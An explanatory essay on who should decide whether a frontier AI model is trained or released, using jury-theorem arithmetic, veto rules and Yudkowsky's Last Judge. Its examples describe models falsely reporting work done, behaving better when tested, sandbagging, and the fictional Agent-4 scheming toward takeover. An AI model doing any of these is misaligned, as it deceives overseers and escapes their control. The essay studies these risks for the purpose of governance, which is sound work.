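# Who Should Decide Whether a Powerful AI Project Goes Ahead: Its Developers, Its Executives or Outside Reviewers

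## What is decided, and who could decide it

Before a new AI model goes on sale, someone has to decide whether to release it. Suppose the model is the successor to one that people already use. It writes better than the old model and finishes longer jobs without help, but in the company's honesty tests it claims to have done work that it skipped in 5 tasks out of 100, compared with 2 for the old model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced a decision much like this one in September 2026, when it withdrew the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

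A go/no-go decision determines whether a project moves to its next stage, is put on hold or ends. People disagree about who should make this decision for powerful AI systems. The developers know the model best because they built and tested it. The executives and directors of the laboratory (the company that employs the developers) have to answer for the model. Most of the people a bad decision could hurt don't work for any laboratory, which is the main reason some want outside reviewers or governments to have a say.

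### Four decisions in the life of a model

Release comes late in the process, though it is the decision the public hears about. A laboratory first has to *fund* a model, which mostly means setting aside computing time for it. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive stage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards first. So safety can be a reason to question the spending even before there is a model to test.

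Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and a grader rewards successful attempts. The decision at this stage is whether to continue. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and worked on a smaller scale to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Alignment here means that a model does what people want and stays within what they have permitted.

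Then someone has to *approve* the model for use, usually twice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. Internal use needs its own approval because the model can then affect real systems, well before any customer sees it.

The decision to *terminate* can come at any point, but the later it comes, the more is lost. A laboratory that stops before pretraining gives up only a plan. Retiring a released model takes it away from people who rely on it. If the laboratory has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can retire it completely, because copies stay on other people's machines.

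The four decisions also differ in what happens when nobody makes them. Training can't start without a budget, and a model shouldn't be released without approval, but a training run that has started continues until somebody stops it. A laboratory can therefore continue training without deliberately choosing to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged a related gap in September 2026, writing that the industry's earlier safety rules dealt mainly with completed models, "not what happens during their development process" (quoted by ETV Bharat in *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview*, 2026).

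### What a safety review works with

Whoever decides needs evidence about the model's conduct, and much of it comes from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what people want and keeps to its permissions. A tester might ask the model to repair a program without opening the folder that holds customer records, log its actions, and compare the log with the model's own account. After hundreds of such tasks, the tester can calculate how often the model oversteps its permissions and how often it gives a false report. These rates apply only to situations the testers thought of. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than in ordinary use. In its guidelines of September 2026, OpenAI asks developers to track whether this recognition happens, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026).

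A laboratory publishes its rules for acting on the evidence in a safety framework, which sets out which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides whether those safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that could significantly increase an existing danger ("High"), and also during development for one that could create a new kind of severe harm ("Critical"). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine included conditions for halting a release, leaving three without any, and eight included conditions for halting development.

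Most of these thresholds concern what a model could help someone do, such as build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A rise in false reports from 2 to 5 in 100 would cross few of them, so the typical framework would be of little help to the people deciding on the example model.

A safety case could help them more. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. For the example model, the main claim might be that its false reports will cause no serious harm in office work. Smaller claims, each with its own evidence, would support it: that the rate stays near 5 in 100 outside the tests, that monitoring software catches most false reports, and that users can undo the consequences of the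 rest. A reviewer can challenge each of these separately. The first looks weakest, for the reasons just given about tests. A safety case requires the laboratory to explain why it believes the model is safe, whereas with evaluations alone a model tends to pass when testers find nothing wrong.

OpenAI now writes safety cases before large reinforcement learning runs as well as doing safety work before releases, according to Altman's posts. But in the guidelines that The Indian Express reported, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

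### Two questions in "judging its values"

The definition above uses the word "acceptably". METR likewise says safety frameworks are meant to keep risks at an acceptable level, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk. No test measures acceptability. When people speak of judging an AI system's values, they usually combine the question of what those values are, which is about evidence, with the question of whether they are acceptable, which is not.

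The factual question is how the system will behave and how likely serious harm is. Suppose customers give the example model a million tasks a day. At 5 false reports per 100 tasks, it makes 50,000 false reports a day. If one false report in 100,000 leads to serious damage (for example, a hospital's backup that never ran), serious damage happens about once every two days, compared with about once every five days with the old model. Any of these numbers could be wrong, but more testing or experience would correct them.

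More testing would not settle whether once every two days is too often, given that the new model does useful work the old one could not. That is a normative question about how much risk is acceptable to the people who would bear it, and which values the system should have. Someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before anyone can calculate a decision threshold. Ordinary design choices also involve values. Drawing on an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Digital Trends described the goal in *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* (2026) as a model that respects its boundaries but keeps working when a task gets hard. A model that stops more often to ask permission will finish fewer jobs on its own, so somebody has to choose the balance.

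Developers know most about the factual question. They chose what training would reward, they have read the transcripts in which the model went wrong, and they know which tests resemble the training material closely enough to inflate the result. But of the numbers in the example, they can measure only the rate of false reports. The number of tasks and the damage per false report depend on customers and the people those customers serve.

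This knowledge gives developers no special authority over the normative question. An engineer can show that a bridge will probably stand for a thousand years without showing that the people who live under it should accept the remaining risk. The engineer's willingness to cross doesn't settle that question either if other people do most of the crossing. AI developers are in the same position, and they stand to gain more from the technology than most of the people exposed to its risks.

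A developer could correctly object that the two questions cannot be fully separated. Before anyone can count false reports, someone has to decide what counts as one, and whether a model that leaves out an embarrassing detail has been dishonest is partly a question of values. Developers make normative choices whenever they design a test. This is a good reason for them to write those choices down where other people can dispute them, but it doesn't justify leaving the choices to developers alone.

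Executives have no better claim to decide, and OpenAI's leaders have said so for years. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for "strong public oversight" of decisions to deploy the most powerful systems. In September 2026, the company wrote that whether to let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", as Business Today reported in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) says that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer".

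The laboratories' procedures give society few ways to help decide how much risk is acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors", as quoted in Tech Policy Press's *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind's framework a score of 10% for consulting the public or regulators on its risk tolerance, having found no evidence that the company asked the public how much risk it would accept. Part of the reason is that nobody has a settled method for defining risk acceptance criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem and includes affected members of the public among those who should work on it. Until there is a method, the laboratories decide what risk is acceptable themselves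 each time they release a model.

### The candidates

Five groups could hold the power to decide, alone or in some combination.

| Candidate | Knows first-hand | Gains if the project goes ahead | Risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Training history, failed tests, individual transcripts | Credit for the work, often shares in the company | Their position if they object, their reputation if the model does harm |
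| Chief executive | Budget, customers, rivals, legal exposure | Revenue and a lead over rivals | Dismissal or lawsuits after a disaster, lost business after a delay |
| Board | Company finances and strategy; the model mostly through reports | Growth of the company or progress towards its stated mission | Legal liability, the confidence of investors and staff |
| Outside assessors | Results from several laboratories, as far as each allows access | Fees, access, influence | Lost access after a harsh report, discredit after a missed danger |
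| Government | Security threats, the law, complaints from the public | Economic growth and national strength | Blame for a disaster, or for falling behind other countries |

In practice the groups overlap. Laboratories have put internal review bodies between developers and senior leadership. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists two safety councils at Google DeepMind and a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI, which evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. Governments can also affect a release without a formal licensing system. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, two weeks after the Commerce Department had put export controls on models from Anthropic.

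Much of the argument inside companies is between developers and the executives and directors with authority over the project. Developers can claim that they know the system and can spot problems early. OpenAI's own researchers noticed the behaviour that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could have. Developers without authority can only try to persuade, or resign if that fails. One of the safety leaders who left OpenAI in 2024 said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). This is one side's account, from someone who was leaving, but it illustrates how late a warning can reach outsiders when the person giving it has no power to stop anything.

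The standard objection to letting developers decide is that they are attached to their own work. People who have spent a year on a model want to see it used, and tend to read ambiguous test results in its favour. This applies most strongly to the team that trained the model. Employees whose job is to find its faults have less reason to be attached to it, and may even lean towards delay, because a missed danger would embarrass them while a needless delay would mostly affect other people. An arrangement that gives the decision to "the developers" therefore has to specify which ones.

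Executives can argue that they are accountable, since a board can dismiss a chief executive and investors can sue a company that misleads them. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares in 2026, it disclosed a delay to its pretraining in its prospectus. *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches, 2026) points out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Executives also have a broader view. A tester who has found a fault in one model may not know that the company's computing clusters are open to theft, or that a rival is about to release something worse.

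Commercial pressure is the usual reason for distrusting executives. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It then raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. But OpenAI says that its pause in training and evaluation in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that his company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it does not. Such pauses are some evidence that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. It is much harder to know how often they do, because a company that goes ahead against its testers'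 advice has no reason to announce it.

Decision-makers also learn about the model secondhand. In the example, a tester has read five transcripts in which the model lied about its work. The head of testing sees a rate of 5 in 100, and the directors may read that the model is slightly less honest than the previous one and that safeguards are in place. Each summary can be accurate and still omit details that would have changed the decision, such as that all five lies were about backups.

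Amodei does not think the companies should make the final decision. He has proposed a law that would require laboratories to assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block training, internal use or release (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, 2026). He argues that a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, considers a slower pace insufficient and says Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Under such a ban, nobody inside or outside a laboratory would have the authority to approve a system of that kind.

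## One signature, a majority or several vetoes

Choosing executives or a regulator to make the decision doesn't settle how many people have to agree before a model can go on sale. A laboratory can require one signature, take a majority vote, or give several people a veto, which lets each of them stop a project but not start one. Each rule leads to a different mix of mistakes, which can be calculated with a small example.

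Suppose, for illustration, that any judge (an engineer, a director or an outside assessor) wrongly passes 20% of unsafe systems and wrongly blocks 20% of safe ones. An unsafe system here is one that will cause serious harm after release. If one judge decides alone, both error rates stay at 20%.

### Three independent judges

Now suppose three judges examine the system independently, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is wrong if exactly two judges err or all three do. The chance that two particular judges err and the third does not is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, and there are three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two err is 0.096. The chance that all three err is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The majority therefore errs 10.4% of the time on safe and unsafe systems alike, about half as often as a single judge.

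If all three judges must approve, an unsafe system passes only when every judge errs, which happens 0.8% of the time. But a safe system then needs three correct verdicts, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the panel blocks it 48.8% of the time. If one approval is enough, the panel passes 48.8% of unsafe systems and blocks 0.8% of safe ones.

This comparison assumes that the judges are equally skilled whether a project needs one signature, a majority or everyone's approval. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, argued that the way an organisation connects its decision-makers affects both the errors they make and how those errors combine. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) compared committees, whose members all examine every project, with two other forms. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level,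 and each higher level sees only the projects that the level below has approved. In a polyarchy, approval by any one unit is enough.

A hierarchy has the same error rates as a committee in which everyone holds a veto, but it needs fewer examinations. With three levels and the error rates above, an unsafe system goes through 1.24 examinations on average and a safe one 2.44, because the first level usually stops an unsafe system. A committee of three always carries out three. The hierarchy is slower, however, because each level waits for the one below, and delay matters to a laboratory whose rivals are about to release something.

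### The same evidence three times

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. Under the theorem, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls these two conditions competence and independence. In the example, a majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time and a majority of eleven 1.2%.

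A majority vote is more reliable than a single judge if each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Both conditions are doubtful for judges of AI systems, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could mislead most of the people who examine it. If each judge independently passed such a model 60% of the time, a majority of three would pass it 64.8% of the time and a majority of five 68.3%, so adding judges would make the decision worse.

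Independence fails more routinely. Everyone on a release committee may be reading the same test report. Suppose the three judges share a single verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, with each judge wrong 20% of the time in both cases. The majority then errs 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 15.2% of the time. With three vetoes, an unsafe system passes 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4% of the time, thirteen times as often as when the judges are always independent.

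| Who must approve | Unsafe system passes, independent judges | Safe system blocked, independent judges | Unsafe system passes, shared error | Safe system blocked, shared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| All three | 0.8% | 48.8% | 10.4% | 34.4% |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 0.8% | 34.4% | 10.4% |

When judges share a verdict half the time, adding more of them hardly helps, because the shared verdicts alone cause errors in 10% of all decisions, regardless of the number of judges. A majority of eleven such judges errs 10.6% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of three independent judges. A laboratory with three judges would therefore gain more by giving them different tests and transcripts, or by including an assessor whose income does not depend on the release, than by having eight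 more people sign the same report.

Separate evidence is hard to arrange, though. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that there is a basic tension between voters' independence and their competence. In a laboratory, for example, people need to read the transcripts in which a model went wrong to judge it well, but if they all read the same transcripts, they can all be misled by the same ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge groups seem infallible only because of unjustified premises, though they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable. Sah and Stiglitz remark that an organisation could easily reach perfect decisions if evaluations cost nothing, but this also depends on the evaluations being independent. In the example with a common verdict, even free reviews would never bring the error rate below 10%.

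Shared error also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence. One judge's approval multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 4, since judges pass safe systems 80% of the time and unsafe ones 20%. Three independent approvals multiply the odds by 64. If the judges give a common verdict half the time and decide independently otherwise, three approvals multiply the odds by only about 6.3, not much more than one approval does. When such a panel unanimously passes an unsafe system, the judges are repeating a common verdict in 96% of cases. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that if someone may have captured the judges, the optimal rule can be to acquit when they convict unanimously and to convict when some of them dissent. It cites the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, as an example. A release committee need not reject every model its members unanimously approve, but its chair could reasonably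 ask each member what they examined that the others didn't.

These calculations assume that one option is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann describe as the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems. The theorems can therefore help with the factual question about a model, but not with the normative one.

### How much risk is too much

To choose between the rules, someone has to compare the cost of releasing an unsafe system with the cost of blocking a safe one. Let B be the benefit of a release that goes well, L the loss from one that causes serious harm, and p the probability of that harm. A release brings an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B and an expected loss of p × L. The benefit is larger only if

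p < B / (B + L).

If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1/100, so the model should be released only if the probability of harm is below 1%. Sah and Stiglitz measure the quality of an organisation's available projects by dividing the expected loss from bad ones by the expected gain from good ones. This ratio equals 1 at the threshold, so their model gives the same formula. They prove that a majority vote is best when the ratio is 1 and judges make both kinds of error equally often. As the ratio rises, the best rule requires more approvals.

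Suppose that before any review, 10% of models like this one are unsafe, and a model can be released only if the probability of harm is below 1%. After one approval the probability is 2.7%, which is too high. After three independent approvals it falls to 0.17%, so the model can be released. But if the three judges, each with a veto, repeat a common verdict half the time, their unanimous approval leaves the probability at 1.7%, which is still above the threshold.

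This is a good argument for several vetoes over very dangerous systems if the veto holders have separate evidence, but not for giving everyone a veto. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on hierarchies and polyarchies, finds that these pure forms are usually suboptimal. With independent judges, requiring four approvals out of five passes an unsafe system 0.7% of the time and blocks a safe one 26.3% of the time. Both rates are lower than when three out of three must approve, but the rule requires two more judges.

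The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. A company that kept all of B but bore only a tenth of L would weigh B against 9.9B, which gives a threshold of 1/10.9, or about 9%. One signature would be more than enough for it. The company would almost be willing to release the model without any review, since the initial probability of harm was 10%, just above its threshold. The company and the public could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still reach opposite decisions.

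A company could fairly answer that it does not keep all of B, because its customers benefit too. If it received a tenth of the benefit and bore a tenth of the loss, its threshold would return to 1%. The gap appears when a company's share of the gains exceeds its share of the losses. This seems likely for the worst harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

Someone still has to put a value on L, which is the normative question again. It is also easy to overestimate B. If two months of further work would make the model safe, the relevant benefit is what people gain by having it two months earlier, which may be a small fraction of the model's lifetime value. Using the smaller figure lowers the threshold.

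### When judges think about one another

So far the judges have reported what they found, but real judges may also consider how their colleagues will vote. Suppose a judge holds one of three vetoes and her own tests suggest that the model is unsafe. Her veto changes the outcome only if the other two judges have approved. If she assumes that they have, and that they had good reasons, she weighs two favourable verdicts against her own unfavourable one. With the numbers above, she would put the probability of harm at 2.7%, so she would approve the model if she accepted the company's 9% threshold.

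But the other two may be reasoning in the same way, each deferring to favourable evidence that the others never had. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models this behaviour in criminal juries and shows that requiring unanimity can make wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both common, and that a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. If release committees behave the same way, adding vetoes could let more unsafe systems through. But the judge in the example would still use her veto if she applied the 1% threshold, so the danger is greatest where reviewers have adopted the company's tolerance for risk.

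Sah and Stiglitz had considered strategic voters ten years earlier and reached a more reassuring result. In their model, each judge does best to follow their own evidence, whatever the others do, if judges approve good projects at least half the time and bad ones at most half the time. But they compared this only with voting against the evidence, not with approving regardless of it, which is what the judge in the example is tempted to do.

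Experiments support part of the theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people voted under majority or unanimity rules, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. But the groups' verdicts fit the theory less well than the individual votes did, so it would be too strong to say that vetoes backfire in practice.

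Discussion could help, since a judge who hears her colleagues' evidence doesn't have to guess at it. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. Discussion can also lead judges to a common verdict, which makes three judges little better than one. A committee could reduce that risk by having members write down their findings before they meet.

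Another objection is that people take less care when someone else will check their work. Sah and Stiglitz noticed a related effect on morale, which is that more important decisions need more people's approval, so each person matters less. If this makes judges careless, the benefit of a group can disappear. If each judge's error rate rises from 20% to about 29%, a majority of three independent judges does no better than one careful judge. If each of the three has a veto instead, the rate at which each passes unsafe systems would have to rise to about 58% before the panel passed more of them than one careful judge.

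One argument for single sign-off is that a sole signatory cannot shift blame to a co-signer. Requiring two named people to sign, as Anthropic does, keeps responsibility fairly clear while adding a veto. Two independent judges with the example's error rates would pass 4% of unsafe systems and block 36% of safe ones.

### Several laboratories at once

A veto inside one company does not stop another company from going ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which several parties can each take an action that affects everyone. If N parties each have an independent probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if five laboratories could each release the same kind of dangerous system and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance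 that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

Sah and Stiglitz remark in a footnote that an economy of many firms is roughly a polyarchy of hierarchies, and the description fits the AI industry. Each laboratory may require several approvals, but one laboratory's approval is enough for a system to be released. If five laboratories each used the three-veto rule with a common verdict half the time, each would pass the unsafe system 10.4% of the time, and the chance that at least one released it would be 42%. This assumes that the laboratories err independently. The figure would be lower if they all relied on the same faulty test.

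Bostrom and colleagues assume that all the parties want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates. The most optimistic party acts, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. The winner may have paid too much because, as Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, all the other bidders had their own estimates of what the item was worth.

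One remedy is for each party to ask what it would believe if it knew it was the most optimistic in the group. Bostrom and colleagues model a case where the uncertainty in estimates is about as large as the variation in the projects' values. If only one party is able to act, it should go ahead when its estimate of the value is above zero. Each of two parties should require 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four should require 1. Bostrom and colleagues also propose a majority vote among everyone able to act. With five laboratories and a 10% error rate, a vote would cut the chance of a wrongful release from 41% to 0.9%, if the outvoted laboratories complied.

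People would disagree about who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the means to carry it out. If only the leading laboratories voted on whether to release an AI, the vote would have this bias and would also exclude nearly everyone the release could harm.

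Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to their principle, which is that much historical progress came from people who ignored what their contemporaries thought. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history does not clearly favour their principle. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that earlier societies may have suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful corrective. Neither explanation shows whether independent action would do more good than harm in AI. Ellsberg's example does suggest treating disclosing a danger differently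 from creating one.

The same mathematics is also an argument against vetoes. If five people can each block a project, and each independently has a 10% chance of blocking a good one by mistake, a good project is blocked 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution.

### Setting up a committee

A laboratory that chooses a committee must also decide whether the committee's votes will be advisory or binding. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, consider both options for a body meant to promote ethical conduct in an AI company. They expect a binding board to be more effective, and many companies to refuse one for that reason. A board outside the company can bind it by contract, but a company that ignores the board is at most liable for breach of contract. Damages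 would be of little use after the release of a dangerous model's weights, because they wouldn't retrieve the copies.

Advisers can still publish their advice or resign. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the plan but effectively ended the board.

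A company's directors can appoint the members themselves or set up a separate committee to do it. Some reviewers are directors themselves, as on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Schuett and colleagues think that a board is more independent if it chooses its own later members, and that nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision. But independence from management isn't enough for the arithmetic to hold, because members whom the company cannot dismiss will still repeat its mistakes if they see only its summary of the tests.

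Reviewers with better access to evidence tend to be less independent of management. According to Schuett and colleagues, employees can more easily get information and understand how the company works, but management can disband an internal board at will. Outsiders are harder to silence but take longer to learn what is going on. A board could send members to research meetings or invite safety engineers to explain the results of an outside audit. Commissioning its own tests would be better still.

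A board's quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, affects how few votes can decide a matter. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six, but if seven attend and the rules count only those present, four votes are enough. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a quorum or majority could bias a board towards inaction. If too few members of an AI laboratory's board take part, a release that needs the board's approval is delayed, but a training run that continues unless the board stops it can go on. The board also needs the power to call urgent meetings itself, or the company could avoid a vote by not asking for one.

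Google's outside council did not last long enough to test most of these choices. In 2019 the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight members, who were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Employees petitioned to remove two controversial members, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it. Schuett and colleagues partly blame the appointments, and recommend that people with enough time and expertise choose the first members. Even with better appointments, a council that met every three months could hardly have reviewed individual releases.

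## Proposals for a final judge of an AI's values

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) considers whether to start a hypothetical AI so capable that it would determine humanity's future. A release committee can often correct a mistake with the next model, but nobody could correct this decision afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed what goal the programmers should give the AI and whether somebody should be able to veto the result.

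### Working out what people would want

Yudkowsky distinguishes what people ask for from what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Someone who knew the diamond was in box B wouldn't help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts.

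The AI would apply this idea to everyone alive, modeling each person's mind and predicting what that person would want with more knowledge and more time to think. It would also account for the kind of person each of them hopes to be. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI would not count the killing among Fred's wishes. Because people change one another's minds, the AI would also predict how they would develop together. It would then look for wishes that these predicted people share and act on those. If their wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would ask a programmer or shut itself down.

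Yudkowsky suggested that agreement should depend on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, suppose our distant descendants would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thought this wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Before he finished the essay, though, he decided that such rules might make the starting design too hard to correct, and that it should include them only if they wouldn't.

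The programmers would choose a procedure for getting the answers from humanity. To explain why, Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to members of al-Qaeda who were programming such an AI and honestly feared getting it wrong. He would not want them to build their own morality into it, so he thinks he shouldn't build in his.

The procedure could still produce something terrible. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even in their improved versions, they might vote to deprive the other 20% of any say. He refuses to rule this out with a list of rights because he expects that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong. The remaining safeguard is to check the outcome before the AI acts.

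### A judge who can only say yes or no

Yudkowsky calls the person who would carry out this check the Last Judge. The programmers would appoint someone tolerant and broad-minded to look at the predicted outcome and "return one bit of information, 1 or 0". The judge could stop the AI but could not alter what it was going to do. Yudkowsky holds the programmers to the same limit, allowing them off switches but not "steering wheels".

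If the judge could edit the predicted future, it would contain whatever the judge preferred, which would defeat the purpose of asking humanity. A judge who could settle 20 yes-or-no features of the future would be choosing among about a million futures (2^20), while a judge with one veto chooses only between the predicted future and no AI. Limiting the judge to a veto also gives people less reason to bribe or threaten the judge, since they couldn't use the judge to obtain a future of their own design.

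Repeated vetoes weaken this protection. If the programmers revise the procedure after each refusal, a judge who keeps refusing ends up selecting one outcome from many. Selecting one of n outcomes takes log₂ n bits. Yudkowsky would allow at least three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, but he warns against sixteen, which would be 4 bits. A veto is safer than editing only if somebody limits the number of attempts.

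Yudkowsky argues that a refusal leaves humanity no worse off. This is true only if nobody else is about to finish a worse system, and he expected plenty of careless people to try. If one of them would succeed two years later, the judge should compare the predicted future with the one that system would produce, not with the present. Yudkowsky partly accepts this, saying that after several failed attempts it might be better to continue, despite complaints of unfairness, than to "give up and let humanity perish".

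He also asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans of 1800 could have seen the America of 2000, he writes, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He considers it certain that something in a good future would horrify people today. The judge's horror would therefore be poor evidence that a future is bad. If 90% of good futures and 99% of bad ones would horrify the judge, for example, horror would multiply the odds that a future is bad by only 1.1.

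The judge couldn't see much of the future either. Suppose the judge reads 1,000 randomly chosen predicted lives at an hour each, which takes 25 working weeks, and finds nothing terrible. If 0.3% of people, or 24 million out of 8 billion, were going to lead terrible lives, there would still be a 5% chance that the sample included none of them (0.997^1000). Summaries would let the judge cover more lives, but the AI under review would have to write them.

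The forecast itself has the same weakness. Yudkowsky's general rule is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do, so he would want the AI to be much better than its programmers at checking its own design before anyone started it. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account edited by Yudkowsky and others, recommends the proposal only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals. An AI aligned that well would presumably give the judge an honest forecast, which the judge could use to catch a badly chosen procedure. But the Last Judge would be little protection against a dishonest AI, which could forecast a pleasant future and then do something else.

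The programmers could also keep looking until they found a judge who agreed with them. If one plausible candidate in ten would approve a bad outcome, programmers who interviewed twenty would meet two such people on average. An international body could appoint the judge instead, but governments would then have a reason to fight over the choice, and Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. He leaves open whether a Last Judge is necessary, and calls one "nontrivial to set up safely".

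Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the broader idea of ratification, in which people review an AI's plans before the AI carries them out. A plan for one hospital is much easier to judge than a forecast of everyone's future, and reviewers who wrongly approved one plan might still stop the next if they noticed the mistake in time. But if each plan gave the AI slightly more control over the hospital's records, staff and money, the reviewers might find each one reasonable until they no longer had the power to stop the next.

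### A committee vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a fictional scenario about a race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. It has two endings, and a committee's vote on whether to keep using a suspect AI determines which one follows. Because the vote is fictional, it shows only one view of how such a vote could go.

Agent-4, the suspect system, does most of OpenBrain's research. It is secretly planning to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec, OpenBrain's written statement of how its AIs should behave. The company's safety researchers don't know this, but they have some evidence. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise interferes with its workings, as if it had been devoting part of its ability to holding back. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and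 takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks.

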